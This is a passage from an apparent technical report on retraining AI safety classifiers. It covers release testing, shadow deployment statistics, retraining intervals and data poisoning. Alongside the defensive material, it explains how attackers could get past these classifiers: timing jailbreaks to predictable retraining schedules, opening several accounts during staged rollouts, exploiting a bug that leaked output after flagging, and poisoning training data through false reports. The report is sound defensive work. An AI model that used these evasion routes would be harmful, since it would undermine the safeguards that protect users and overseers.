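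Working faster on one threat helps only if the team fixes more threats each month. If labelling is the bottleneck, a faster training run leaves the computers idle for longer. The team could handle the most severe threats first, but it would then never fix some of the mild ones. It could also group related threats and label their examples together.

SESG can handle 7.5 threats a month with time to spare. At 16 to 24 hours each, they take 120 to 180 of the month's roughly 730 hours, even if SESG handles them one at a time. Staff spend about 15 hours confirming them. Updates still have to wait for release review, so a slow review could create a new backlog.

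The old backlog may have grown more slowly than the table suggests. Sangfor counted the 15 threats while SESG was monitoring traffic, and the earlier team may have noticed fewer. Threats that no one notices don't enter a backlog, though users can still exploit them.

### Testing old attacks and harmless look-alikes

A release test needs attacks that the new classifier has not trained on. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from people whose work had never gone into the training data. This helps keep near-copies of training examples out of the test.

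The number of test attacks limits how low a miss rate the developer can establish. If the classifier blocks all of *n* independent attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Blocking all of thirty attacks shows only that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that a classifier blocks more than 99% of uses, as Anthropic reported for the June bypass, takes about 300 attacks if it blocks them all, and more if it misses any. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt are much weaker evidence, because the classifier will probably treat them all alike.

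The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack. After a fix for a hacking jailbreak, these would include ordinary debugging and questions from students learning security. In June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its classifiers restricting help with advanced AI development might produce more false positives as it refined them to respond to new threats. Axios reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after Anthropic's latest update.

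Developers should test the whole product as well as the classifier. During the bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error.

### Shadow deployment and how much traffic it needs

Test prompts are only a rough guide to how often a classifier will flag live requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that three earlier designs, with thresholds based on a target of 0.1% on WildChat, had refusal rates of 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% on production traffic. The final design flagged 0.05% in its shadow deployment.

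A company can run two versions of a classifier in shadow deployment and have staff review the flagged requests to find out which were harmless. It cannot measure the miss rate this way, because attacks that both versions miss look like other unflagged traffic.

Suppose the current classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05% and the developer wants to know whether the new one has doubled it to 0.10%. The number of harmless requests needed for each version is approximately

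*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With *p*₁ = 0.0005 and *p*₂ = 0.001, *n* is about 47,000. The developer would expect about 24 false positives from the old version and 47 from the new one.

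The formula assumes that each version handles different requests. In shadow deployment, both versions can score the same requests, which sometimes reduces the number needed. About 16,000 requests are enough if the new version repeats all of the old version's mistakes and makes an equal number of new ones, but the number stays near 47,000 if their mistakes do not overlap.

A live trial on 1% of traffic needs about 32,000 harmless requests for the new version, because the old version handles so many that its rate is known almost exactly. The time this takes depends on the size of the service:

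| Harmless requests a day | Time for 47,000 in shadow deployment | Time for 32,000 in a 1% live trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 days | Almost 9 years |
| 100,000 | 11 hours | 32 days |
| 10 million | 7 minutes | 8 hours |

A small service cannot detect a doubling in the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks before an urgent release. But if it receives 1,000 harmless requests a day, a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% would add only one wrongly blocked request every two days. Its developer can test the new version on a public collection of ordinary conversations to catch larger errors, and watch for complaints after release.

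A large service can collect enough requests in minutes, but seven minutes of traffic on a Monday morning will not represent the whole week, so the service should sample requests from different times and countries.

The overall rate can also hide a serious problem in one subject. Suppose coding makes up 10% of harmless requests, and an update raises its false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5% and changes nothing else. The overall rate rises only to 0.095%, and detecting that increase takes about 56,000 requests per version. Detecting the increase in coding alone takes roughly 2,000 coding requests per version. Coding is an obvious subject to check first after a fix for a hacking jailbreak.

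### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad version, but users still on the old version can exploit the attack. Suppose the new version covers 1% of accounts on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and everyone from the fourth. Compared with an immediate full release, the rollout adds an average of 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.39 days to the exposure window.

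Attackers can exploit a gradual release by opening several accounts. If a random half of accounts have the new version, an attacker with five accounts has a 97% chance that at least one still uses the old classifier. For a severe attack, a company with plenty of traffic may do better to run a short shadow deployment and then release the new version to everyone at once.

If the new version causes problems, the company can return to the previous one (a rollback). This restores the old false positive rate but also reopens the gap that the update closed, so the company should keep its stopgap in place until the new version has proved reliable. It should also decide before release what would trigger a rollback, so that staff don't have to argue about how many complaints are too many while they are arriving.

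### Starting again or updating the current classifier

A developer can retrain a classifier by starting from the base model, the general language model it was built from, and training on all the old and new examples. Continuing to train the current classifier on the new examples is faster, but can make it less accurate on the kinds of examples it learned earlier.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a collapse in performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on new data. One remedy is replay, which mixes a small set of old examples into the new training data. The developer has to let the classifier change enough to learn new attacks, but not so much that it forgets the old ones.

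AdaptiveGuard updates the current classifier. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. For half of the ten attacks they tested, AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate within two updates, each using a single prompt. They then compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter:

| Update method | Median share of the new attack caught | Median F1 score on 954 ordinary-language prompts |
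|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.0 |
| LoRA | 100% | 85.2 |

A classifier that blocked everything would score 80.3, because 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful requests. Full fine-tuning scored between 80.0 and 80.1 for all ten attacks, which suggests that the classifier had learned to block nearly everything. The updates contained only jailbreak prompts, so nothing in them taught the classifier to keep allowing harmless requests. A release test has to include harmless requests, because blocking everything would also catch 100% of the new attack.

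LoRA avoided most of this damage. Yang and colleagues also updated one classifier on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test prompt. But they tested each attack right after the update for that attack, so the result does not show whether the tenth update weakened the defence against the first.

SESG starts again from the base model for each update. This keeps old threats in the training data and makes mistakes easier to undo. If Sangfor finds bad labels in the third update, whether from an error or from examples planted by attackers, it can remove them and retrain. A developer who had built the fourth and fifth updates on top of the third would have to go back to the second and redo the later ones.

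Starting again also suits a change of policy, once someone has corrected or removed the outdated examples.

Retraining from the start takes longer as the data grows. Sangfor's original classifier had about 200,000 training records. If SESG keeps 2,400 examples for each threat and 7.5 threats arrive every month, it will add 216,000 examples in a year. Keeping the original records as well would roughly double the training set, and the 6 hours of training could become 12. That is still manageable for a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, but a much larger one might need a limit on old examples.

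A store of known attacks avoids this kind of forgetting because adding an example does not change the model. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent can also search for newly published jailbreak datasets at an interval the operator sets, such as weekly or monthly. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, which does not guarantee that their labels are correct.

None of the published experiments covered here compares full retraining with small updates on the same classifier and data. SESG's advantage over AdaptiveGuard could come from retraining from scratch, from its different model, or from its different training method. A developer can use both approaches by responding to an urgent attack with a LoRA update that mixes in some old and harmless examples, then replacing that update at the next full retraining.

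## Choosing how often to retrain

A company that can retrain a classifier in a day still has to decide when to do so. It can retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday, or wait for a trigger, such as a confirmed attack or an automatic alarm. It can also update continually, adding each example as soon as it has a trusted label. The most detailed experiment on retraining a jailbreak detector suggests that the schedule can matter less than the source of the labels.

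### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to test how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from the dataset used in the paper *Do Anything Now*, and about 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them.

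Archived copies of JailbreakChat show how many votes each jailbreak had on a given day, but not how often people used it, so the researchers simulated usage. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random from the 76 that suited the study, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They added a different harmful question to each.

A detector with 3 billion parameters was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate (the share of jailbreaks it missed) rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

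The researchers then retrained the detector every week on all the data so far. In one version, people labelled every new prompt. In the other, the detector from the previous week supplied the labels (self-training). The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the nine months:

| Retraining after the first month | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
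| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with self-training | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training matched human labelling without any new work from people. Weekly retraining may not have been necessary, since monthly self-training also caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose a detector blocks prompts that score above 0.5, and a slightly altered jailbreak scores 0.7. The detector labels it harmful, and after retraining it gives similar prompts a score of 0.95. The next version can then differ a little more from the original and still score above 0.5. But if a completely new jailbreak scores 0.1, the detector wrongly labels it harmless, and retraining lowers the scores of similar prompts even further.

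This probably explains why the self-trained detector missed most of the AutoDAN and GCG attacks. Active Monitoring, which tests what a prompt does, can supply some of the missing labels. In the main data, the self-trained detector missed some jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, and Active Monitoring caught three-quarters of them.

### When self-training fails

Self-training did much worse when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The self-trained detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so they compared results at 1% and 0.3%:

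| Labels after the first week | False positive rate | Weekly retraining | Monthly retraining | Bimonthly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Self-training | 1% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Human | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Self-training | 0.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

A detector that was never retrained caught 98.0% at the 1% rate and 95.5% at the 0.3% rate. Self-training was therefore worse than no retraining at the 1% rate, and only weekly self-training clearly helped at the 0.3% rate. The researchers ran each of these tests once. When they repeated their main experiment, the fixed detector's result had a margin of error of 2 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

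Classifiers retrained bimonthly on human labels caught almost as many jailbreaks as those retrained weekly. Longer gaps between retraining reduced detection more with self-training, because each version labeled prompts that had drifted further from its training data. A company that relies on self-training therefore has more reason to retrain often than one with good human labels.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. They went back to a month of initial labels, weekly self-training and a false positive rate of 1%:

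| Share of prompts used for retraining | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| The most uncertain 50% | 97.8% |
| The most uncertain 25% | 97.8% |
| The most uncertain 10% | 96.8% |

Even the 50% version did slightly worse than the fixed detector. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so concentrating on those prompts raises the share of wrong labels. But the researchers did not try a random half of the prompts, which would have shown how much of the shortfall came from having less data.

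Smaller classifiers take less compute to retrain, but the labels they generated themselves were less reliable. TinyLlama, a model about a third the size, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% rate without retraining, 94.6% with self-training and 99.7% with human labels. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the larger model, self-training lowered detection from 96.4% to 95.6%, but human labels raised it to 99.9%.

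### What the experiment leaves out

The human-label version had no label lag because people labelled every prompt from one week in time for the next week's detector. The researchers call this infeasible in practice. The result therefore shows how well retraining can work when labels are perfect and prompt.

Jailbreaks were also far more common in the data than on a real service. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, so a detector that caught 99.7% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1% would label about 3,888 jailbreaks and 20 harmless prompts as harmful. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the same detector would label about 997 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones as harmful in every million. About half of the examples labeled harmful in its next training set would then be harmless. A company could use a stricter threshold for training labels than for blocking, but the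 training set would then lose some of the newer jailbreaks.

The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so each template was used about 39 times. A detector that had learned a template then had many more chances to catch it. The researchers also counted each template as starting on the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the earlier period when a real attack might spread among a few people before anyone notices it.

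The data covers only single prompts, mostly general-purpose jailbreaks shared publicly in 2023. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. Private attacks, multi-turn attacks and attacks adapted to each release could all change faster.

Newer work does not settle how far the results apply today. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* cites the decline of the fixed detector but does not repeat the retraining experiment. Other security classifiers decline at widely varying rates. In *PP3D* (2025), a detector of manipulative web pages caught 97.8% of campaigns collected well after its training data, without retraining and at a false positive rate of 1%. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors of web addresses generated automatically by malware declined rapidly within a year or two, so yearly retraining helped only briefly.

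Retraining on ordinary new examples may also do little against an attacker who adapts. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested this on malware detectors. Retraining for drift improved performance on ordinary files, but attackers with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training on deliberately disguised malware cut their success rate to almost zero but did little to keep up with drift. Simply combining the two methods left the attackers' success rate at 19.4%, while a more careful combination lowered it to 0.6% and handled drift almost as well as ordinary retraining. A safety classifier team should test each new version against adaptive attacks, even if the update was meant only to address ordinary drift.

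### The cheapest interval

Frequent updates cost money, and infrequent updates leave attacks open for longer. Let *K* be the cost of an update, including computing, staff time and testing. Let *λ* be the number of new attacks a day that get past the classifier, and *h* the daily harm from each one while it stays open. If the company retrains every *C* days, an attack's examples wait an average of *C*/2 days for the next round, so

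cost per day = *K* ÷ *C* + *λ* × *h* × *C* ÷ 2.

The first part falls as the interval gets longer, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

*C*\* = √(2*K* ÷ (*λh*)).

Suppose an update costs $8,000, a new attack gets through every four days (*λ* = 0.25) and the company values the harm from an open attack at $1,000 a day. The best interval is √(16,000 ÷ 250) = 8 days:

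| Interval | Updates, per day | Harm from waiting, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $8,000 | $125 | $8,125 |
| 4 days | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 8 days | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 16 days | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 30 days | $267 | $3,750 | $4,017 |

The dollar figures are invented, but the attack rate matches the 15 threats in two months that Ming and colleagues counted at Sangfor. The exact interval matters little near the minimum cost. A weekly schedule would cost less than 1% more than an eight-day one and would be much easier to staff.

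The table excludes harm that occurs during discovery, labelling and release, which no retraining schedule can prevent. These steps took 18 days in total in the earlier example of the mean exposure window. With the figures here, that delay costs another 18 × $250 = $4,500 a day, more than twice the $2,000 in the table. Cutting the label lag from ten days to five would save $1,250 a day.

The formula also assumes that an attack does the same harm every day. If a published jailbreak is spreading rapidly, the company should retrain sooner. But if a stopgap blocks three-quarters of an attack's uses, *h* falls to $250 and the best interval doubles to 16 days.

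### When nobody knows the harm

The hardest number to estimate is *h*. A company can look up its computing bill, but it can only guess at the harm from a day in which a few strangers get better advice on hacking. Fortunately, the best interval depends on the square root of *h*, so a tenfold error in *h* changes the interval by a factor of only about three. The table shows what happens if the company chooses eight days and the true harm is different:

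| True daily harm per open attack | Best interval | Lowest cost per day | Cost per day at 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 days | $632 | $1,100 |
| $1,000 | 8 days | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | 2.5 days | $6,325 | $11,000 |

A tenfold error in estimating the harm raises the cost by 74% in either direction, but overestimating it wastes $468 a day, while underestimating it wastes $4,675 a day.

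A company that is unsure of *h* should therefore retrain more often than its middle estimate suggests. If the three values in the table are equally likely, their average is $3,700, and the interval with the lowest expected cost is about 4 days. A small chance of a disaster can shorten the interval even more. If there is a 99% chance that *h* is $1,000 and a 1% chance that it is $1 million, the average is about $11,000 and the best interval falls to 2.4 days.

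The company can keep a slower schedule and start an extra retraining round when it confirms a severe attack. Running every update at the pace such an attack would require is wasteful, because the attack may never come.

### Schedules, triggers and continual updates

Suppose the company drops its schedule and starts an update whenever it confirms an attack. It then pays *λK* a day for updates, and no examples wait for a round. It could also wait until several attacks have accumulated. If it retrains when *n* are waiting and attacks arrive at random, the average cost per day is

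*λK* ÷ *n* + *h* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

With *K* = $8,000 and *h* = $1,000, the best option depends on how often attacks arrive:

| New attacks | Best fixed schedule | Update after every attack | Update when the best number are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 days | $894 (every 18 days) | $400 | $400 (one waiting) |
| One every 4 days | $2,000 (every 8 days) | $2,000 | $1,500 (two waiting) |
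| One a day | $4,000 (every 4 days) | $8,000 | $3,500 (four waiting) |

Updating after every attack is cheaper than following a schedule if the best schedule would collect fewer than two attacks per round. When attacks are more frequent, grouping them is cheaper. Some scheduled rounds will also have no new attack to learn from. If attacks come every four days on average and rounds run every eight, this happens in about one round in seven.

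A company that waits for a second attack before updating its classifier needs a time limit, or the first could go unfixed for months. It could also account for severity by keeping a running total of the estimated harm from all unfixed attacks and starting an update when the total reaches the cost of one. On its own, an attack that does $1,000 of harm a day would trigger an update after eight days, and one that does $10,000 a day would trigger one in less than a day.

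A company that retrains only after confirmed attacks depends on somebody noticing them. A month without confirmed attacks may mean that the classifier is working or that attacks went unnoticed. A slow fixed schedule gives the company a regular chance to add randomly sampled traffic, check old labels and correct for gradual changes that no single incident reveals.

Automatic alarms are a poor reason to retrain right away. Leong points out that the alarms in the study detected a change in the classifier's scores, which can happen without a drop in accuracy. An alarm also doesn't supply labels, so a company that retrained immediately would have to use the classifier's own labels, which are least reliable when the traffic has changed suddenly.

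A safer response is to have staff examine the traffic, or to screen it more strictly until they have done so. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* tested stricter screening. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the same stream for stricter review. With this step added, two existing jailbreak defences intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

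Continual updating makes sense when each update is very cheap. With the same attack rate and harm, daily updates are best if each costs $125. Retraining and testing a classifier will rarely cost so little, but adding an example to a store of known attacks might. Chang and colleagues built a system of this kind, and in their tests it caught 93.9% of attacks from more than ten families. A company could update such a store every day and retrain the classifier less often.

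### Letting the data decide

The formula for *C*\* assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate. Two studies instead tested methods for deciding after each batch of data whether an update is worth its cost.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compares the cost of retraining a model with the errors that result from keeping the old one. It gives most weight to errors on inputs similar to users' current queries. For example, if users ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats is no reason to retrain a model that predicts house prices. A classifier team could similarly give priority to attacks that people are currently using.

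They tested three rules, each tuned on earlier data. One retrains when the estimated loss in the current batch passes a threshold, another when the accumulated loss does, and the third at a fixed interval. The table shows how much more each rule cost, on average, than the best possible choices in hindsight:

| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss passes a threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
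| Accumulated loss passes a threshold | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| Fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |

Retraining at a fixed interval did as well as the other tuned rules on flight delays, where the researchers suspect a regular pattern in the data. On electricity prices, never retraining was better than retraining at a fixed interval and far better than retraining whenever the ADWIN drift detector raised an alarm. ADWIN triggered retraining 20 times on that data, compared with an average of 2.4 for the best choices, because it ignored the resources each update required.

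Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast how accurate the current model and possible future ones will be. Their method then retrains if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total future cost, one that the real cost should exceed only 5% of the time. They express the cost of an update as

*α* = cost of one update ÷ cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

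On the electricity data, they compared cheap updates (*α* = 0.1) with expensive ones (*α* = 0.9):

| Method | Updates when cheap | Total cost | Updates when expensive | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best choices in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

Forecasting had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's threshold rule narrowly beat it on the seventh. Forecasting also performed nearly as well when the researchers gave it the wrong value of *α*, which is encouraging for a company that can only guess at the harm from an attack.

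Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many updates can be worthwhile. If training on one more period's data never changes the error rate by more than *L*, then over *T* periods

best number of updates ≤ *T* − √(*α* ÷ *L*).

With *T* = 12 months, *α* = 1 and *L* = 0.01, the limit is 12 − √100 = 2 updates a year. A company can use this limit to rule out a monthly schedule before building anything more elaborate.

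However, these methods could recommend far too few updates if applied directly to a safety classifier. Both studies gave every mistake the same weight when measuring performance. If a new jailbreak makes up 200 of a million requests, missing all of them changes overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so a forecast of accuracy would barely change, even if the requests were about nerve agents. The company would have to weight each mistake by its harm, which again raises the problem of estimating *h*. Both methods also need fresh labels to evaluate the current model, and neither can forecast an attack that resembles nothing in past data.

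### Attackers who time their moves

A predictable retraining schedule lets an attacker time an attack to just miss a training round. Someone who tests a set of jailbreaks against every release can learn when updates arrive and which jailbreaks still work, then save a working one to use just after a round.

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, analyse a similar problem as a game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any time by paying to make a move, but neither sees when the other moves. Each tries to maximise

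benefit = share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time.

If neither player learns anything during the game, the best approach is to move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. This beats any schedule with independent random gaps and the same average rate, because with random gaps some moves come too soon after the previous one to achieve much.

The result changes if the attacker learns, on making a move, when the defender last moved. If the defender moves on a regular schedule, the attacker can work out when the next move will come, move immediately afterwards and stay in control almost all the time. The defender does better with exponential timing, in which the chance of a move in the next hour is always the same, so knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker predict the next move.

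Adding a short fixed delay before each random wait further improves the defender's results. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues report that when a move takes the same resources for both sides, the defender's benefit is 0.126 with exponential timing and 0.15 with the added delay. When the attacker's moves take four times the resources of the defender's, the benefits rise to 0.75 and 0.85. The best random timing against this kind of attacker was still an open problem.

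For safety classifiers, random timing has a price. The table compares four schedules with an average gap of 8 days between training rounds. Waits are in days:

| Gap between rounds | Average wait, attack at a random time | Average wait, attack just after a round | Chance the next round comes within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 days | 4.0 | 8 | 0% |
| Random, between 6 and 10 days | 4.1 | 8 | 25% |
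| 4 days plus a random wait averaging 4 | 5.0 | 8 | 53% |
| Exponential | 8.0 | 8 | 58% |

An attacker who starts just after a round has an average of 8 days before the next one under all four schedules. Exponential timing makes the next round unpredictable, which could disrupt a project that needs a full week of answers. But it doubles the average time until the next round for attacks that start at random times, because more of them start during long gaps. Varying the gap by a couple of days adds almost nothing to that average and makes it harder to time an attack to the start of a round.

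A separate process for urgent attacks should help more than retraining at random times. If a confirmed severe attack can trigger retraining on any day, an attacker gains little from knowing the regular schedule.

### Where the FlipIt comparison fails

Bowers and colleagues apply FlipIt to password resets and recommend random intervals instead of the common 90-day rule. A reset locks out whoever stole the old password, even if nobody noticed the theft. Retraining a classifier more often would not necessarily restore control in the same way, because the new version may miss an undiscovered jailbreak just as the old one did.

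Attackers can also check a classifier much more easily than FlipIt allows. In the basic game, a player can find out who has control only by making a move, which reduces their payoff. An attacker can send one prompt to see whether a jailbreak still works, so the company cannot hide a release for long by randomizing its timing. *Threshold FlipThem* describes a variant in which checking who has control reduces a player's payoff less than moving does, which is closer to the attacker's position. The company has no equally easy way to check for jailbreaks it has never seen.

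*BG-FlipIn* (2025) lists another of the game's assumptions, that a player controls either all of the resource or none of it. Classifiers don't fit this assumption, because a classifier can block one jailbreak while missing another, or block a jailbreak's questions about weapons but not its questions about hacking. Classifiers also face many attackers, who can share what they find.

Sharing jailbreaks weakens one of FlipIt's more hopeful results, that an attacker does best to give up if the defender moves often enough, because each attack then takes more effort than the brief period of control is worth. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes so much work that it is worthwhile only if the jailbreak lasts at least ten days. A company that always blocked new jailbreaks within a week would remove the incentive to look for one. Weekly retraining alone would not achieve this, because the earlier example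 still had a mean exposure window of 21.5 days. But someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum has done none of the work of finding it, so even one day of use may be worth the trouble.

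## Poisoning through reports and collected attacks

Retraining can help an attacker who supplies some of the training data. A feedback channel is any route by which outside behaviour becomes training data, such as user reports, bug reports or attacks collected from live traffic. Poisoning means planting examples or reports in a feedback channel so that the next classifier learns something false. A company that retrains quickly from new reports has less time to notice planted ones, so some measures that shorten the exposure window also make poisoning easier.

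### What an attacker can control

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes integrity attacks, which make a classifier miss harmful items, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the classifier becomes unusable, for example by making it block harmless items. Availability attacks could also help someone who wants to misuse an AI model, because a company may loosen or switch off a classifier that blocks too many ordinary requests.

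How much an outsider controls depends on the channel:

| Feedback channel | What an outsider chooses | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | The example, the claimed label and the timing | The user, unless staff check |
| Bug bounty | The example, the claim and the timing | Staff, after reproducing the attack |
| Attacks collected from live traffic | The wording and the timing | Staff or another classifier |
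| Public jailbreak collections | The example and its label | The publisher, unless staff relabel it |

Huang and colleagues thought people were unlikely to deliberately mislabel mail in their own spam filter. They expected more trouble from webmail, where many users may be spammers. Some companies don't let outsiders label training examples. Securelist, a website of the security company Kaspersky, describes a spam model that learns from the verdicts of a separate anti-spam engine, so spammers can influence the examples but can't label them directly.

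Huang and colleagues also advise defenders to assume the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender uses. The training data is easier to keep secret, although the attacker will know any examples they submitted.

### How correctly labelled spam broke SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The researchers imagined an organisation that retrained the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers. The filter always learned the attacker's emails as spam, which was the correct label because they were unwanted.

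SpamBayes scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in good email. Leaving out an adjustment for words with few examples, the formula is

word score = *s* ÷ (*s* + *g*),

where *s* is the share of the training spam that contains the word and *g* is the share of the good email that contains it. A score near 1 suggests spam. The table uses invented counts to show what happens when 100 attack emails containing both words join 5,000 good emails and 5,000 spam emails:

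| Word | Good emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Common | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

A common word's spam score hardly changes because the filter has seen the word so often. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in future mail, but most emails contain a few rare words. The attackers therefore filled each attack email with a huge vocabulary, in one version the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online discussions. When they controlled 1% of 10,000 training emails, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

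The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker supplied. When attack emails made up 2% of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original training mail. A limit on email length would have made this attack harder, although Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to such checks.

They also tested a narrower attack, in which a dishonest contractor wants to keep a rival's bid out of a client's inbox. The contractor sends the client spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the rival's name and products. When the contractor had a 50% chance of guessing each word in the bid and added 100 such emails to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the bid 32% of the time. Other mail would be mostly unaffected, so the client would have little reason to suspect the filter.

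In both attacks, a reviewer who checked only the labels would have approved every attack email. An AI company has the same problem if its staff confirm that a reported example is harmful but don't check what else a classifier might learn from it.

### False reports at Gmail

Attackers can also submit false labels. *The War Against Spam*, by Google's Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons affected senders' reputations and helped train its filters. Many users rarely or never clicked either button, and few looked in their spam folder for good mail.

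When honest reports are scarce, an attacker doesn't need many false ones. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 10,000 people and 2% of them report it. If the spammer then marked the same message as "not spam" from 300 accounts, the false reports would outnumber the 200 honest ones, and a filter that counted every report equally would learn to classify the message as legitimate.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four mass attempts to shift Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, doesn't say how far any attempt moved the filter, so we know that attackers consider the method worth trying but not how well it works.

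People also use reports against legitimate content. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein found a black-market post about using Google to get rid of a competitor, and saw attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's content, sometimes to get those people punished. He advises never letting feedback trigger a penalty directly. A company should first check whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence. For an AI company, this applies to both suspending a reported account and training on a reported conversation.

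### Gradual poisoning

An attacker may be able to do more damage by spreading the poisoning over several retraining rounds. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that looks for unusual surges of traffic in a large computer network. To flood a victim with traffic without setting off the detector, the attacker first adds traffic along the same route while the detector is learning what is normal.

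Adding 10% to the average traffic on the poisoned links during one week of preparation raised the chance of evading detection from 4% to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% each week, the chance reached 50% after three weeks.

The slow version works because each week's detector filters the next week's training data. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the operator removes everything the current detector flags and retrains on the rest. A small amount of extra traffic gets through, and the new detector accepts it as normal, so the attacker can then add slightly more. Huang and colleagues report that increases of 5% or 15% a week raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks but were harder to notice.

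The researchers tested slow poisoning on simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week. They had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week even without an attack. They argue that the simulation should have been an easy case for the detector. The test doesn't show how well an attacker could plan several weeks ahead on a network whose traffic keeps changing.

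Their defence replaces statistics that a few extreme values can distort. The average of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 is 12. Changing the 14 to 100 raises the average to 29.2, but the median is still 12. The original detector used one of these easily distorted statistics to find the directions in which traffic varied most. The new detector used a measure based on medians instead, and poisoning affected it much less.

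*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that attackers could poison neural-network detectors for industrial control systems, but that these detectors seemed more robust to poisoning than those in other fields.

A safety classifier retrained on its own labels has the same weakness as the traffic detector, because the old version's labels determine what the new one learns. Slow poisoning is therefore another reason to compare each release with both the previous one and a trusted older version.

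### How far a limited attacker can shift a detector

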